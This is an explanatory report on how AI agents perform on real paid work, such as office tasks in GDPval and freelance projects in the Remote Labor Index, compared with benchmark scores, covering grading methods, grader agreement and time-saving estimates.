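# Tests of AI agents on real work and why their results differ from benchmark scores

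## What benchmark scores measure and what tests on real work add

Since 2025, several research groups have tested AI models on work that people do for pay, including office reports and spreadsheets, freelance design and video projects, changes to software that other people maintain, and the ordinary tasks of a research institute. The results are often poor compared with the same models' scores on benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule, which developers and outside testers use to compare models. Some results on paid work have improved quickly since the first tests, so a result is hard to interpret without knowing which model was tested, in what month, and how its work was scored.

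The tests concern AI agents, which are AI models that work through a task in many steps, using tools such as a command line, a browser or desktop software. A simple chatbot stops after returning an answer, but an agent opens a file, runs a program, reads the result and chooses its next step, and may continue like this for hours. A language model can't do this by itself, because it only takes in text or images and produces text. It needs software that carries out its commands and feeds back the results. This software, called a scaffold (many testers call it a harness), also supplies the model's standing instructions and memory.

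Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two common scaffolds, both built for programming. *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the Center for AI Safety's update on tests with freelance projects, describes adding a tool to each that lets the agent operate a drawing or video program by repeatedly taking a screenshot, then clicking or typing. Memory matters on long jobs because a model can take in only so much text at once. When a session reached that limit, Codex used to summarize it, and the summary could leave out why an earlier fix had failed. According to *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of a model, Codex can now also keep notes and search the earlier text.

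The choice of scaffold can change a score substantially. ARC-AGI-3 is a reasoning test made of small, unfamiliar game-like worlds whose rules the player has to work out. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on it in the standard setup and 100% in a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. These figures come from the test's maker, ARC Prize, and appear in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

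### How an agent benchmark works

MirrorCode, a coding benchmark developed by the research institute Epoch AI with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, is an unusually clean example of how benchmarks are built. In each task, the agent has to write a program that behaves exactly like an existing command-line program. It gets the documentation and a working copy that it can run without limit, but not the source code. Each input has one right output, so a computer can grade the new program.

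Agents do very well at rebuilding existing programs. Tom Adamczewski, the engineer who did most of the work on MirrorCode, described one that they rebuilt, a converter for the text format Markdown whose original has about 16,000 lines of code. He guessed that an experienced engineer without AI would need several weeks to do the same, though he called this estimate extremely speculative. He said agents can do it because the task is specified so precisely that they can always measure their progress.

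In most agent benchmarks, the task is self-contained, the goal is clear, and a program checks the answer. SWE-bench Verified, for years the standard coding benchmark, uses real bug reports and runs the project's tests on the agent's fix, though some of those tests reject correct fixes.

In automated grading, a program or an AI judge scores the work instead of a person. A program is cheap and consistent, but it can mark only work with a checkable answer. For a legal memo or a consulting report, some benchmarks give an AI judge a rubric, a list of separate requirements to mark the work against. Human graders can assess nearly anything. For a long time they cost too much for benchmarks with a thousand questions, but they have become affordable for small sets of large tasks. When the Center for AI Safety tried an AI judge in place of human graders on its freelance projects, the judge ranked the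 models in roughly the right order but scored the newest ones far too high.

Even a benchmark with a simple design can have flaws in its details. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that, in its latest round of benchmark reviews, Epoch graded one benchmark as verified and three as flawed, and could not reach a verdict on four more because too little about them had been published.

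### Where the scores stand

Scores on conventional benchmarks were high by late 2026. OpenAI reported in September that GPT-6 Astra scored 74.1% on DeepSWE, a software engineering benchmark. On OSWorld 2.0, where an agent operates desktop software through the screen, it scored 72.6% with partial credit, on the tasks that need no internet connection. It correctly answered 96.0% of GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science questions that experts wrote so that a web search would not turn up the answers. On ARC-AGI-3 it scored 99.9% in OpenAI's own scaffold, where its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol scored 17.8%.

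These models were no longer the newest by December. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (17 November 2026), by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first and GPT-6.2 Astra second on the firm's general index. On its index for coding agents, GPT-6.2 Astra did no better than GPT-6 Astra, so the September coding figure is probably still a fair guide for OpenAI's models.

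Developers keep releasing harder tests because the old ones saturate, meaning that the best models score too close to the maximum for the test to distinguish between them. GPQA took about two years to saturate, which is long for a benchmark. Scores also differ by subject. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* breaks down the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 points to 164 overall but trailed it by 164 to 167 on software engineering.

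In the same tables, GPT-6 Astra scored 41.4% on AutomationBench, which OpenAI lists under professional work. That was more than double its predecessor's 18.1% but less than half its GPQA score.

### Two kinds of validity

An accurate benchmark score can still mislead if the test doesn't measure what its makers or users say it measures. Whether it does is called construct validity. GPQA Diamond has good construct validity as a test of answering hard, self-contained science questions, and a model that scores 96% on it can answer such questions. People often describe it as a test of PhD-level science, but it has poor construct validity as a test of doing science. A working scientist also chooses the question, runs the experiment and notices when the equipment is at fault, and GPQA tests none of these skills.

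A test result has external validity if it holds outside the conditions of the test. In GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of office work, the model receives a task with the documents it needs and returns a file. A high score is good evidence of how well the model does tasks presented this way. The result may not carry over to a job where an accountant first has to find out which of three spreadsheets a colleague last corrected.

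Greg Burnham, who leads benchmarking at Epoch AI, argued on the institute's podcast that, barring outright cheating, the only safe conclusion from a score is that the model can do tasks like those in the benchmark. People go wrong when they infer more than that. Adamczewski partly agreed, but objected that nobody can say exactly which tasks count as similar. He said that in 2020 he would have expected a model that could answer half of GPQA to have much larger economic effects than the world actually saw. He suspects that turning long, complicated jobs into benchmark tasks leaves something out, and that better design may not fully fix this. Burnham's rule is the better guide to reading a single score, but Adamczewski's concern is a good reason to accept the expense of testing paid work directly.

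*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) attributes the gap between benchmark scores and results on real work partly to how benchmarks are built. Benchmark makers often set the difficulty relative to earlier models rather than people, and they favor tasks that are easy to grade. Developers also sometimes train models to do well on particular benchmarks.

Tests on real work use tasks and standards from the workplace. The Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety built with Scale AI, consists of freelance projects that professionals had already completed for clients. Human evaluators compare the agent's deliverable (the files a client would receive) with the professional's. Epoch grades an agent's output against the requirements it would set for its own staff, and the agent has to gather context and use tools much as an employee would.

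Testing agents on real work improves construct validity a good deal. It improves external validity less, because the tasks still come from particular people or organizations. Mantell and Stewart report that Epoch's October 2026 test had 11 tasks, all from one institute. Most projects in the Remote Labor Index produce visual or audio work, such as a 3D model or an animation, so a low success rate there is weak evidence about how well agents handle payroll or contract law.

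### Three questions that people run together

People arguing about AI and work often confuse three questions: whether AI can do a task alone to an acceptable standard, whether it makes a person faster, and whether more work gets finished.

GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and Epoch's tests measure whether AI can do a task alone. So does METR's research on whether software maintainers would accept AI-written code. METR's time horizon also measures this, though its tasks are mostly scored by a program. It is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a stated probability. METR's randomized trial measures speed by comparing tasks that developers did with AI tools and tasks they did without them. Evidence on finished work comes from records of software releases and freelance hiring.

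An agent's success rate doesn't by itself determine whether using the agent saves time. Suppose a job takes a professional *T* hours, an agent gets it right with probability *p*, and checking the agent's work takes *c* hours. If failed attempts are worthless, trying the agent first takes *c* + (1 − *p*)*T* hours on average, which saves time only if *c* is less than *pT*.

The Center for AI Safety's automation rate is the share of projects where evaluators judge the AI's deliverable at least as good as the professional's. The best rate it lists is 15.8%, for Claude Fable 5. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours, according to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report on the index. On a project of that length, trying an agent with a 15.8% success rate saves time on average if checking its work takes less than about 1.8 hours, even though the agent fails at about five projects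 out of six. That limit is higher if the failures contain usable parts and lower if mistakes are hard to spot.

A developer can truthfully report working much faster while the company ships little more, because writing code is only part of producing a release. If it takes up 30% of the time between an idea and a release, doubling its speed shortens the total by only 15%, since review, testing and decisions about what to build take as long as before.

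On the Epoch AI podcast, Burnham suggested that a near-perfect score on GDPval would mean office workers can hand over many self-contained pieces of their work to AI, as programmers already do with bug fixes. In his view, their days would change a lot but their jobs would still exist. Adamczewski noted that OpenAI had presented GDPval as something like a leading indicator of automation, and that productivity statistics had not kept pace with its scores.

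### The studies in order

The studies span 20 months, in which the models changed several times over:

- March 2025: METR introduced the time horizon and put it at about 50 minutes, at a 50% success rate, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.
- July 2025: METR's randomized trial found that experienced open-source developers took 19% longer when they could use the AI tools of early 2025.
- September 2025: OpenAI released GDPval, where graders rated 47.6% of Claude Opus 4.1's deliverables as good as or better than a professional's.
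- October 2025: the Remote Labor Index appeared, with a best automation rate of 2.5%.
- February 2026: Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch, tried to hand his own tasks to AI, which failed all of them.
- March 2026: METR reported that maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written fixes that pass SWE-bench Verified's tests.
- July 2026: Claude Fable 5 reached 16.1% on the 218 Remote Labor Index projects that evaluators had then scored, out of 240, as 新智元 reported; the Center for AI Safety now gives 15.8%.
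- October 2026: the two best models in Epoch's test met 65% of the rubric, where Hong and colleagues set 100% as the mark for automating a task.
- November 2026: Claude Fable 5.2 made a further large gain on the Remote Labor Index, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*.
- November 2026: Epoch tested six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, and none met its employee standard, as Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports.

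## GDPval: AI deliverables compared with those of experienced professionals

In GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of office work, a professional and a model each complete the same task, and a second professional from the same occupation decides which result is better without knowing which one the model produced. At the launch in September 2025, OpenAI researcher Tejal Patwardhan presented GDPval as a way to measure models on real work and not only on academic tests, according to Axios' *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* (2025).

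### How OpenAI built the test

Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) named *GDPval* after gross domestic product and chose its occupations from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. In each sector, they looked for the five mostly digital occupations with the largest total wages. They had GPT-4o label every task listed for a job in O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's occupational database. A job qualified if at least 60% of its tasks were digital, weighted by relevance, importance and frequency. This produced 44 occupations that together earn about $3 trillion a year. Their 2026 conference poster, also titled *GDPval*, lists them all, from lawyers, accountants and registered nurses to concierges and private detectives.

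OpenAI then hired people from these occupations to write tasks. The writers needed at least four years of experience and had 14 on average. About one applicant in ten passed the screening. Each task consists of a request, usually with reference files, and the deliverable a professional produced for it. There are 1,320 tasks, 30 per occupation, and reviewers checked each one at least three times. OpenAI published the requests and reference files for 220 of them, five per occupation, and the 2025 scores come from this public set.

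Patwardhan and colleagues say the average task takes a professional 7 hours, which fits the 404 minutes they use in their cost estimates. The paper also gives the public tasks a mean of 9.5 hours and a median of 5, with a few very long tasks pulling the mean up. These tasks range from half an hour to 100 hours.

GDPval's public tasks cover 26 of O\*NET's 41 general work activities, such as analyzing data, but only 208 (14%) of the 1,470 specific job tasks that the researchers counted.

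### One task from brief to verdict

One of the public tasks is for an audio technician with a touring band, and the full brief appears in Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*. The technician has to send each venue a stage plot, a one-page diagram of where the musicians, microphones and speakers go. The band has five members with different needs:

- The two lead singers listen through earpieces, so the signal from each vocal microphone has to be split. They also want floor speakers, known as wedges, in front of them.
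- The drummer sings without an earpiece and wants a wedge at about the ten o'clock position, carrying both singers' voices.
- The guitarist doesn't sing and wants to hear the guitar in the wedge.
- The bass player wants a microphone for banter and also plays an accordion and an acoustic guitar, each of which needs an adapter box on stage.

The deliverable is a landscape PDF with an icon for every piece of equipment. It must have numbered lists of inputs and outputs at the top, with the wedges numbered counterclockwise from stage right.

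That last instruction is easy to get wrong because stage right means the performers' right. The front of the stage is at the bottom of the page, so stage right is on the left of the diagram. Counting counterclockwise from there gives bass, first singer, second singer, guitar and drums, which is also the order of the musicians' titles in the brief. A model that swaps left and right will misnumber most of the wedges. The brief also places the drum kit "center down stage", meaning near the audience. But bands usually put the drums at the back, and the numbering matches the list of titles only if they are at the back. The model has to guess which position is intended, whereas a technician could quickly check with the band.

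The graders are professionals in the same occupation, in this case audio technicians. They read the brief, rank the unlabeled deliverables and write down their reasons, which takes over an hour per comparison on average. OpenAI ran each model three times on every task and had three people grade each result, which makes nine comparisons per model on each task. Suppose the graders prefer the model's stage plot in three comparisons, call one a tie and prefer the professional's plot in the other five. The model's win-or-tie rate on this task is then 4/9, or 44%. Its overall score is its win-or-tie rate across all 220 tasks.

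The blinding was imperfect. OpenAI's models used a lot of em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok, made by xAI, occasionally referred to itself by name.

### Results in 2025 and since

Claude Opus 4.1, from OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, did best in the first round, with 47.6% wins or ties. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues first described this as just over half the tasks, but corrected it to just under half in the revised version of *GDPVAL*. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 38.8%, according to Aigazine's report on a later model. GPT-4o, released about 15 months earlier, scored 13.7%, according to Business Ghana's *OpenAI says GPT 5 stacks up to humans*.

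Results differed a good deal by file format. Claude did best on every type of file except plain text, where GPT-5 led. Graders liked Claude's page layouts and slides, while GPT-5 was better at following instructions. Part of this difference may come from the jobs, though, because plain text and slides tend to come from different occupations. Models did best on tasks of under two hours, and their win rates fell steadily as tasks got longer.

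To find out why models lost, Patwardhan and colleagues had an AI model sort the graders' written reasons into categories. The table combines some of these categories and shows the share of all deliverables with each fault.

| Fault | Claude Opus 4.1 | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual errors | 2.7% | 2.2% | 3.4% | 3.2% |
| Missing deliverables | 1.8% | 1.4% | 7.8% | 6.0% |
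| Missing content or visuals | 6.2% | 7.9% | 11.5% | 11.7% |
| Wrong file format | 0.6% | 0.8% | 4.2% | 4.9% |
| Unusable files or broken formatting | 3.5% | 5.9% | 6.0% | 9.0% |

Factual errors were fairly rare. More often, a model left out something the brief required, and Gemini and Grok sometimes failed to produce a promised file. These faults explain only some of the losses, since they affected at most about 15% of Claude's deliverables and Claude lost 52% of its comparisons. In most of the other losses, the grader presumably just thought the professional had done a better job.

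Some of the faults were easy to fix. Over half of GPT-5's PDFs contained stray black squares, and 86% of its PowerPoint files had glaring formatting errors. OpenAI wrote a general prompt telling the model to convert its files to images and check them before submitting. The squares disappeared, the share of faulty PowerPoint files fell to 64%, and the win rate rose by 5 percentage points. Letting GPT-5 reason for longer raised the win rate by up to 6.1 points.

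OpenAI's best score then nearly doubled within a few months of the launch. In December 2025, OpenAI reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2. Arora (2025), in *GDPVAL*, called this a win rate, but it includes ties. The more expensive GPT-5.2 Pro scored 74.1%, according to Aigazine, and Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues put the top model at roughly 74% on their 2026 poster. Artificial Analysis has since scored the models of late 2026 on the same public tasks, but with AI judges and on a scale that doesn't convert to these percentages.

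### When trying the model first saves time

Axios reported that AI models could complete the tasks roughly a hundred times faster than the experts. GPT-5 was 90 times faster and 474 times cheaper. These ratios include only the time and cost of producing a file, not of having a person check it and redo the work if it isn't good enough.

Patwardhan and colleagues also estimated the time with that person included. Their formula is the one given earlier for trying an agent first, with the model's running time added:

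E[*T*₁] = *M* + *R* + (1 − *w*)*H*

where E[*T*₁] is the expected time with one attempt, *M* is the time the model takes, *R* is the time a professional needs to review its work, *w* is the probability that the work is good enough, and *H* is the time the professional needs to do the task without AI. On the public tasks, *H* averaged 404 minutes and *R* averaged 109 minutes.

For GPT-5, *w* was 39% and *M* was about 4.5 minutes, which is 90 times as fast as a person. Running the model and reviewing its output takes 113.5 minutes. In 61% of cases the professional then spends another 404 minutes, which adds 246 minutes on average. The total is about 360 minutes instead of 404, so the professional works 1.12 times as fast and saves 11% of the time.

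Trying the model pays if E[*T*₁] is less than *H*, which works out as

*w* > (*M* + *R*) / *H*

With GPT-5's numbers, the right-hand side is 113.5/404, so the threshold for saving time is about 28%. The other models in the paper fit this well. GPT-4o, at 12.5%, made the professional slower, and OpenAI's o4-mini, at 29.1%, saved only 2%. The threshold for saving money is a little lower, at about 24%, because a review cost $86 on average and the professional's own work $361, while GPT-5 cost less than a dollar.

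The professional can also run the model again after a failure. Each new attempt takes another *M* + *R* and has the same probability of success, so the threshold for trying again is still 28%. With no limit on attempts, the expected time is (*M* + *R*)/*w*. This is 291 minutes for GPT-5, which is 1.39 times as fast as working without AI, and about 880 minutes for GPT-4o, which is more than twice as long as working without AI.

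Putting GPT-5.2's 70.9% into the single-attempt formula with the same times gives an expected total of 231 minutes, 1.75 times as fast as the professional working alone. A model that never failed would raise this to only about 3.6 times, because the review would still take 109 minutes. Once models succeed most of the time, faster checking can save more time than a further rise in quality.

The assumptions behind these estimates don't all err in the same direction. Patwardhan and colleagues think the estimates understate how useful the model is. A user who sees what went wrong can improve the prompt, so the second attempt should do better than the first, and people get faster at reviewing with practice. The estimates also leave out the time someone would normally spend checking a human's work. The review time comes from graders who were seeing the task for the first time and had another deliverable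 to compare, whereas someone who set the task would already know what it required. On the other hand, graders only had to say which file was better, while a lawyer who signs a document has to find any mistakes in it, which may take longer.

Using averages also underestimates the time spent redoing failed work, because models fail more often on long tasks, which take the most time to redo. If a model always succeeds at a one-hour task and always fails at a nine-hour one, its average success rate is 50% and the average task length is five hours. The formula then gives 2.5 hours of redoing per task, but the real figure is 4.5 hours. This flaw is worse in the estimate for unlimited attempts, because some tasks may be beyond the model however often it tries. The 1.39 figure is therefore probably too optimistic.

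Finally, it isn't clear how the researchers counted ties. They define *w* as the share of comparisons the model wins outright, but the 39.0% they use for GPT-5 is almost the same as its published win-or-tie rate.

### How often the graders agreed

Two experts who graded the same deliverable agreed 71% of the time. Patwardhan and colleagues scored each verdict as 1 if the grader preferred the model's work, 0 if the grader preferred the professional's, and 0.5 for a tie. They calculated agreement as 1 minus the difference between the two graders' scores, so it counts as half agreement when one grader has a preference and the other calls a tie.

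This agreement rate is lower than it may look, because two people who tossed a coin for each verdict would agree 50% of the time. The experts were less than halfway between that and full agreement. Much of the disagreement is unavoidable because competent people differ about what makes a good slide deck or memo. With about 2,000 comparisons per model, the individual differences largely average out. But random disagreement pushes every score toward 50%, so weak models score too high and strong ones too low.

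OpenAI also trained an automated grader, based on GPT-5, to imitate the experts' grading. It agreed with them 66% of the time, 5 percentage points less than they agreed with one another. It did worse when grading work by OpenAI's stronger models, and the researchers point to earlier evidence that AI models tend to favor their own answers. It also couldn't reliably grade 12 of the 220 tasks, some because they required internet access and others because they used programming languages other than Python. OpenAI offers the grader as a cheap approximation of expert grading but still recommends using human experts.

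### What the score leaves out

GDPval gives the model nearly everything it needs for a task. Graders rated 89% of the public tasks as well specified. In the concierge task on the GDPval poster, the model has to write a guide to taking reservations at a private golf club in Hawaii. It receives one document with the steps and another with the screenshots. Someone has already worked out the procedure and gathered the screenshots, which might be most of the work in a real job.

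To test how much detailed prompts help, Patwardhan and colleagues at OpenAI shortened the prompts to 42% of their original length on average. They removed details such as where to find particular data in the reference files, how to approach the problem and how to format the result. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context. The experiment used an earlier version of the task set, so subtracting its results from the main scores wouldn't give the size of the effect. The direction of the effect is still informative because OpenAI made both the test and the model.

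The model also gets only one attempt. It can't ask the client a question, show a draft to a colleague or respond to comments. This probably makes the test easier in one way, because the client never changes the brief halfway through, and harder in another, because the model gets no feedback that would let it fix a simple misunderstanding. The experts whose deliverables it is compared with also have an advantage, since they wrote the tasks and knew what they meant.

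A win-or-tie rate of 50% is slightly below parity with professionals because ties count toward the rate, though it is often taken as the point where models match them and is called the parity line in the poster. If graders call a tie in 10% of comparisons, two equally good professionals would each win 45% and tie 10%, for a win-or-tie rate of 55%. GPT-5.2's 70.9% is well above parity after any plausible correction for ties, but Claude Opus 4.1 was further below parity than its 47.6% suggests.

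More importantly, comparing two files doesn't establish whether either is usable. OpenAI asked another group of experts to rate the GPT-5 deliverables that had lost to the professional's. They rated about 29% "bad" or "catastrophic", and in 23% of cases they disagreed with the first expert and thought the model's work was better. About half were acceptable but weaker than the professional's. If all of GPT-5's wins and ties were usable as well, about 82% of its deliverables were fit for use, although only 39% matched the professional's. The 82% may be the more relevant figure for an internal memo, but the 39% is more relevant when a client is paying for a 14-year veteran.

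The same ratings give some idea of the risk from severe errors. About 3% of GPT-5's losses, or roughly one in 55 of all its deliverables, were catastrophic, a category that includes giving a wrong diagnosis, insulting a customer and recommending fraud. By the paper's formula, trying GPT-5 once saves about $54 per task. That saving would disappear if reviewers caught none of the catastrophic errors and each cost about $3,000 on average, or if they caught nine in ten and each missed error cost about $30,000. Errors in a hospital or a law firm can easily cost either amount. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate ignores such costs. Professionals make serious mistakes too, but the researchers didn't have the human deliverables rated in this way, so the 3% can't be compared with a human rate.

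OpenAI also has a commercial interest in the results, and it chose the occupations, hired the graders and ran the models. Patwardhan and colleagues explain that the setup differed between models. OpenAI's own models ran through the company's programming interface, with web search and extra software installed, while Claude, Gemini and Grok ran through their makers' apps, which handled files better. A competitor's model still came first, which is the best evidence against a crude bias. OpenAI published the 220 tasks, so outsiders can repeat the test, but any developer can now train a model on them.

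OpenAI acknowledges most of these limits. The researchers call the test a limited first version with only 30 tasks per occupation. It excludes physical work and tasks that involve personal data, specialized company software, communication with other people or a lot of unwritten knowledge. In the revised paper, they add that nobody should use the results to decide whom to hire or fire. According to Business Ghana, OpenAI said it planned versions with more industries and more interaction. In the same article, the company's chief economist, Aaron Chatterji, said that people in these jobs could hand some of their work to AI and spend the time on more valuable things. The evidence supports this claim better than the much stronger claim that AI can do their jobs.

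Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) criticizes the test more sharply. It praises the care that went into the tasks but calls the whole approach of forecasting job automation with benchmarks fundamentally flawed. Epoch AI's *What do economic value benchmarks tell us* reaches a milder conclusion, which matches Burnham's view that high scores would mean more delegation, not the automation of whole jobs. The milder conclusion seems right, because GDPval tests only work that someone has already turned into a clear request.

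### GDPval-AA and the argument over AI judges

Grading a single model takes human experts about 2,000 hours, because each task requires nine comparisons and each comparison takes over an hour. Artificial Analysis therefore runs its own version, GDPval-AA, in which AI models do the grading.

Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes the current version, 2.1. Each model attempts the 220 public tasks once, in the firm's own scaffold, with up to 250 steps per task. One of three judges, GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash or Claude Opus 5, then sees the brief, the reference files and two anonymous submissions, and picks the better submission. Tasks with audio or video always go to Gemini, which can process those files directly.

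Both submissions come from AI models, so there is no win rate against professionals. Artificial Analysis converts the results to Elo ratings, in which the gap between two ratings predicts how often one side will beat the other. It fixes the scale by giving DeepSeek V4.1 Flash a rating of 1600. In late November 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 1866, followed by Meta's Muse Wonder Full with 1857 and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro with 1856. On the usual Elo scale, a lead of 266 points means winning about 82% of comparisons, so Opus 5.5 is clearly ahead of the DeepSeek model. The order of the top three means very little, because a lead of 10 points means winning only about 51% of comparisons and each of their ratings has a margin of error of at least 25 points.

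Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor who studies how people use AI at work, thinks Artificial Analysis should stop reporting GDPval-AA. In April 2026 he called it "not a good benchmark" and said that having a Gemini model judge other models on public questions "tells us nothing", according to gentic.news' *Ethan Mollick Criticizes GDPval-AA Benchmark as 'Not Good'* (2026). He had praised the firm's transparency in general. The original version relied on a single judge, Gemini 3 Pro, and Artificial Analysis said it had tested for bias toward the model's own work, according to systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2*.

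The firm released a second version on 15 June 2026, and Mollick objected again the next day. He complained that AI models still did the judging and that the rating for human work was unclear, according to Blockchain.News' *GDPval AA v2 Benchmark Faces Credibility Questions* (2026). His objections mattered because GDPval-AA then had the largest weight of any test in the firm's Intelligence Index, which many people use to compare models.

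Mollick is right that the ratings can't show whether a professional would accept the work, because no professional looks at it. A judge may give a high rating to a polished document with a wrong number in it. Using three judges makes the result depend less on one model's biases, but it doesn't help if all three miss the same errors. The tasks are also public, so a developer could train a model on them and raise its rating without making it better at other office work.

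GDPval-AA is probably usable as a rough ranking of models, but it should not be read as a measure of how close they are to professional standards. OpenAI's automated grader agreed with experts well above chance, and over thousands of comparisons even a mediocre judge can tell a strong model from a weak one. The Center for AI Safety's AI judge also ranked models in roughly the right order, though its scores for them were inaccurate.

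Artificial Analysis still publishes GDPval-AA but no longer counts it in the Intelligence Index. The index's main test of office work is now AA-Briefcase, which also uses AI models as judges. Its 91 private tasks come from simulated projects that last several weeks and include thousands of source files. Keeping the tasks private makes it harder to train models on them, and the large number of files makes the tasks more like real office work.

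## The Remote Labor Index: freelance projects done from start to finish

Most projects in the Remote Labor Index began as ordinary paid jobs, in which a client hired a freelancer to make something such as an animation, a floor plan or a web game. OpenAI, by contrast, hired professionals to write GDPval's tasks. For the Index, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and tests models, bought copies of the freelancers' finished work and gave the same briefs to AI agents. An agent has to deliver everything the client asked for, without help.

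### Where the projects come from

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, started with the 64 categories of work on Upwork, a website where clients hire freelancers. They advertised in the categories suitable for testing and recruited 358 freelancers, who averaged 2,341 hours of past work on the site. The freelancers sold them 550 finished projects for an average of $41 each, along with the briefs and any files needed. After several rounds of checking, the final set had 240 projects in 23 categories, including about 40 from other sources, mostly work that the team found online and got permission to use.

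The median project took the freelancer 11.5 hours and cost $200. The means are 28.9 hours and $633 because the longest jobs took hundreds of hours. Freelancers reported these figures, so individual ones may be wrong. But longer projects tend to cost more, as expected, and the average length matches that of a sample of 275 other Upwork jobs.

Mazeika and colleagues ruled out many kinds of work before collecting projects. The work couldn't require physical labor, a team or conversations with the client, which excluded tutoring, project management and customer service. Evaluators had to be able to judge the result immediately, which excluded search engine optimization, and open it in a web browser, which excluded desktop software. The researchers also left out most legal work because it contains personal data, and content writing and related categories because AI could already do many of those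 projects.

The largest remaining categories include video, 3D modeling, graphic design, game development, audio and architecture, though there is also some data analysis, translation and contract law. The team published ten projects and keeps the other 230 private so that developers can't train on them.

### How the evaluators decide

For each project, the agent gets the brief, the client's files and a list of file formats that the evaluators can open. The standard prompt tells it not to ask questions. Three evaluators then compare its files with the freelancer's and judge whether a reasonable client would accept the work. They rate it worse than the freelancer's, as good, or better. The majority decides, and a rating of as good or better counts as a success. Evaluators should forgive faults that the freelancer's version shares, such as a missing minor component.

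Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed rubrics, but found that a deliverable could meet every requirement and still fall short of professional standards, especially in design. They switched to a single overall judgment, which took 11.4 minutes on average. That is short for work that usually took a person more than a day, but evaluators could stop as soon as they found a flaw that made the files unusable, and in 2025 such flaws were usually easy to spot.

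The evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, compared with 71% for GDPval's graders, but they weren't necessarily better judges. When nearly every deliverable fails, evaluators will agree about most of them even if they are poor at recognizing the rare success. Two people who each accepted 3% of the deliverables at random would agree 94% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as agents improve, and suggest using more experienced evaluators and giving them more time.

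Unlike GDPval's graders, the evaluators knew which files came from an AI, and their training covered typical AI mistakes. Their acceptances were also checked more thoroughly than their rejections. The team rechecked every accepted deliverable, which could only lower the score. For rejections, two of the researchers rechecked deliverables from 50 random projects. They found no mistakes, but calculated that this was compatible with an error rate of up to 5.8%. Even rare grading mistakes matter when a score is so close to zero. At that error rate, which is the extreme case, the best agent's rate at launch would have been about 8% instead of 2.5%.

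The automation rate also counts a near miss the same as an empty file. Mazeika and colleagues therefore had evaluators compare pairs of AI deliverables and pick the one closer to acceptable or, if both were acceptable, the better one. They converted the results to Elo ratings, with the freelancers fixed at 1,000 and a 400-point lead meaning 10-to-1 odds of being preferred. When the index launched, the Chinese agent Manus had 509 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro had 411, so evaluators would prefer Manus's work about 64% of the time. Evaluators agreed less often on these comparisons, 57% of the time, though they picked opposite winners in only 6% of cases.

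### Results since October 2025

When the index launched, Manus did best, completing six of the 240 projects, or 2.5%. Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed five each, GPT-5 four, ChatGPT agent three and Gemini 2.5 Pro two. Manus's successes were mostly on cheaper jobs. According to Tech Brew's *AI agents still majorly struggle with real-world work* (2025), its six projects were worth $1,720 of the full set's $143,991, or 1.2%. Mantas Mazeika, the lead researcher, told Tech Brew that agents couldn't yet automate people's jobs but that things could look very different in five years.

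Scores changed little over the next few months. On Scale AI's public leaderboard, *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, GPT-5.2 scored 2.5% with medium reasoning effort, although it scored about 71% on GDPval at a higher setting. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 3.75%, and Opus 4.6, running in Anthropic's Claude Cowork agent, had reached 4.17% by February 2026. In July, the Center for AI Safety published results for three newer models, all of which scored above the previous record.

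| Date | Agent | Automation rate | Projects completed | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | 6 | 1.2% to 5.3% |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.17% | 10 | 2.3% to 7.5% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 | 3.8% to 10.1% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 | 5.5% to 12.5% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 | 11.8% to 21.0% |

Scale AI gives no confidence intervals for the automation rate, but they are easy to calculate. The ones in the table use Wilson's formula:

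(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

Here *p* is the success rate, *n* is the number of projects, and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The more familiar formula, *p* ± 1.96√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), is unreliable when *p* is close to zero. Both formulas treat the 240 projects as a random sample from a larger pool of similar work. They account for chance in which projects were selected, but not for grading mistakes or the choice of categories.

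The rise from Manus to Fable 5 can't be due to chance, because their intervals are far apart. Fable 5's lead over Opus 4.8 is also probably real, since two equally good models would differ by 18 projects only about 1% of the time. The order of Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 is much less certain. Even if Opus 4.8 completed every project that GPT-5.5 did, plus five more, two equally good models would produce a split that lopsided about one time in 16. The ranking at launch, when every agent completed between two and six projects, is very weak evidence of which agents were better.

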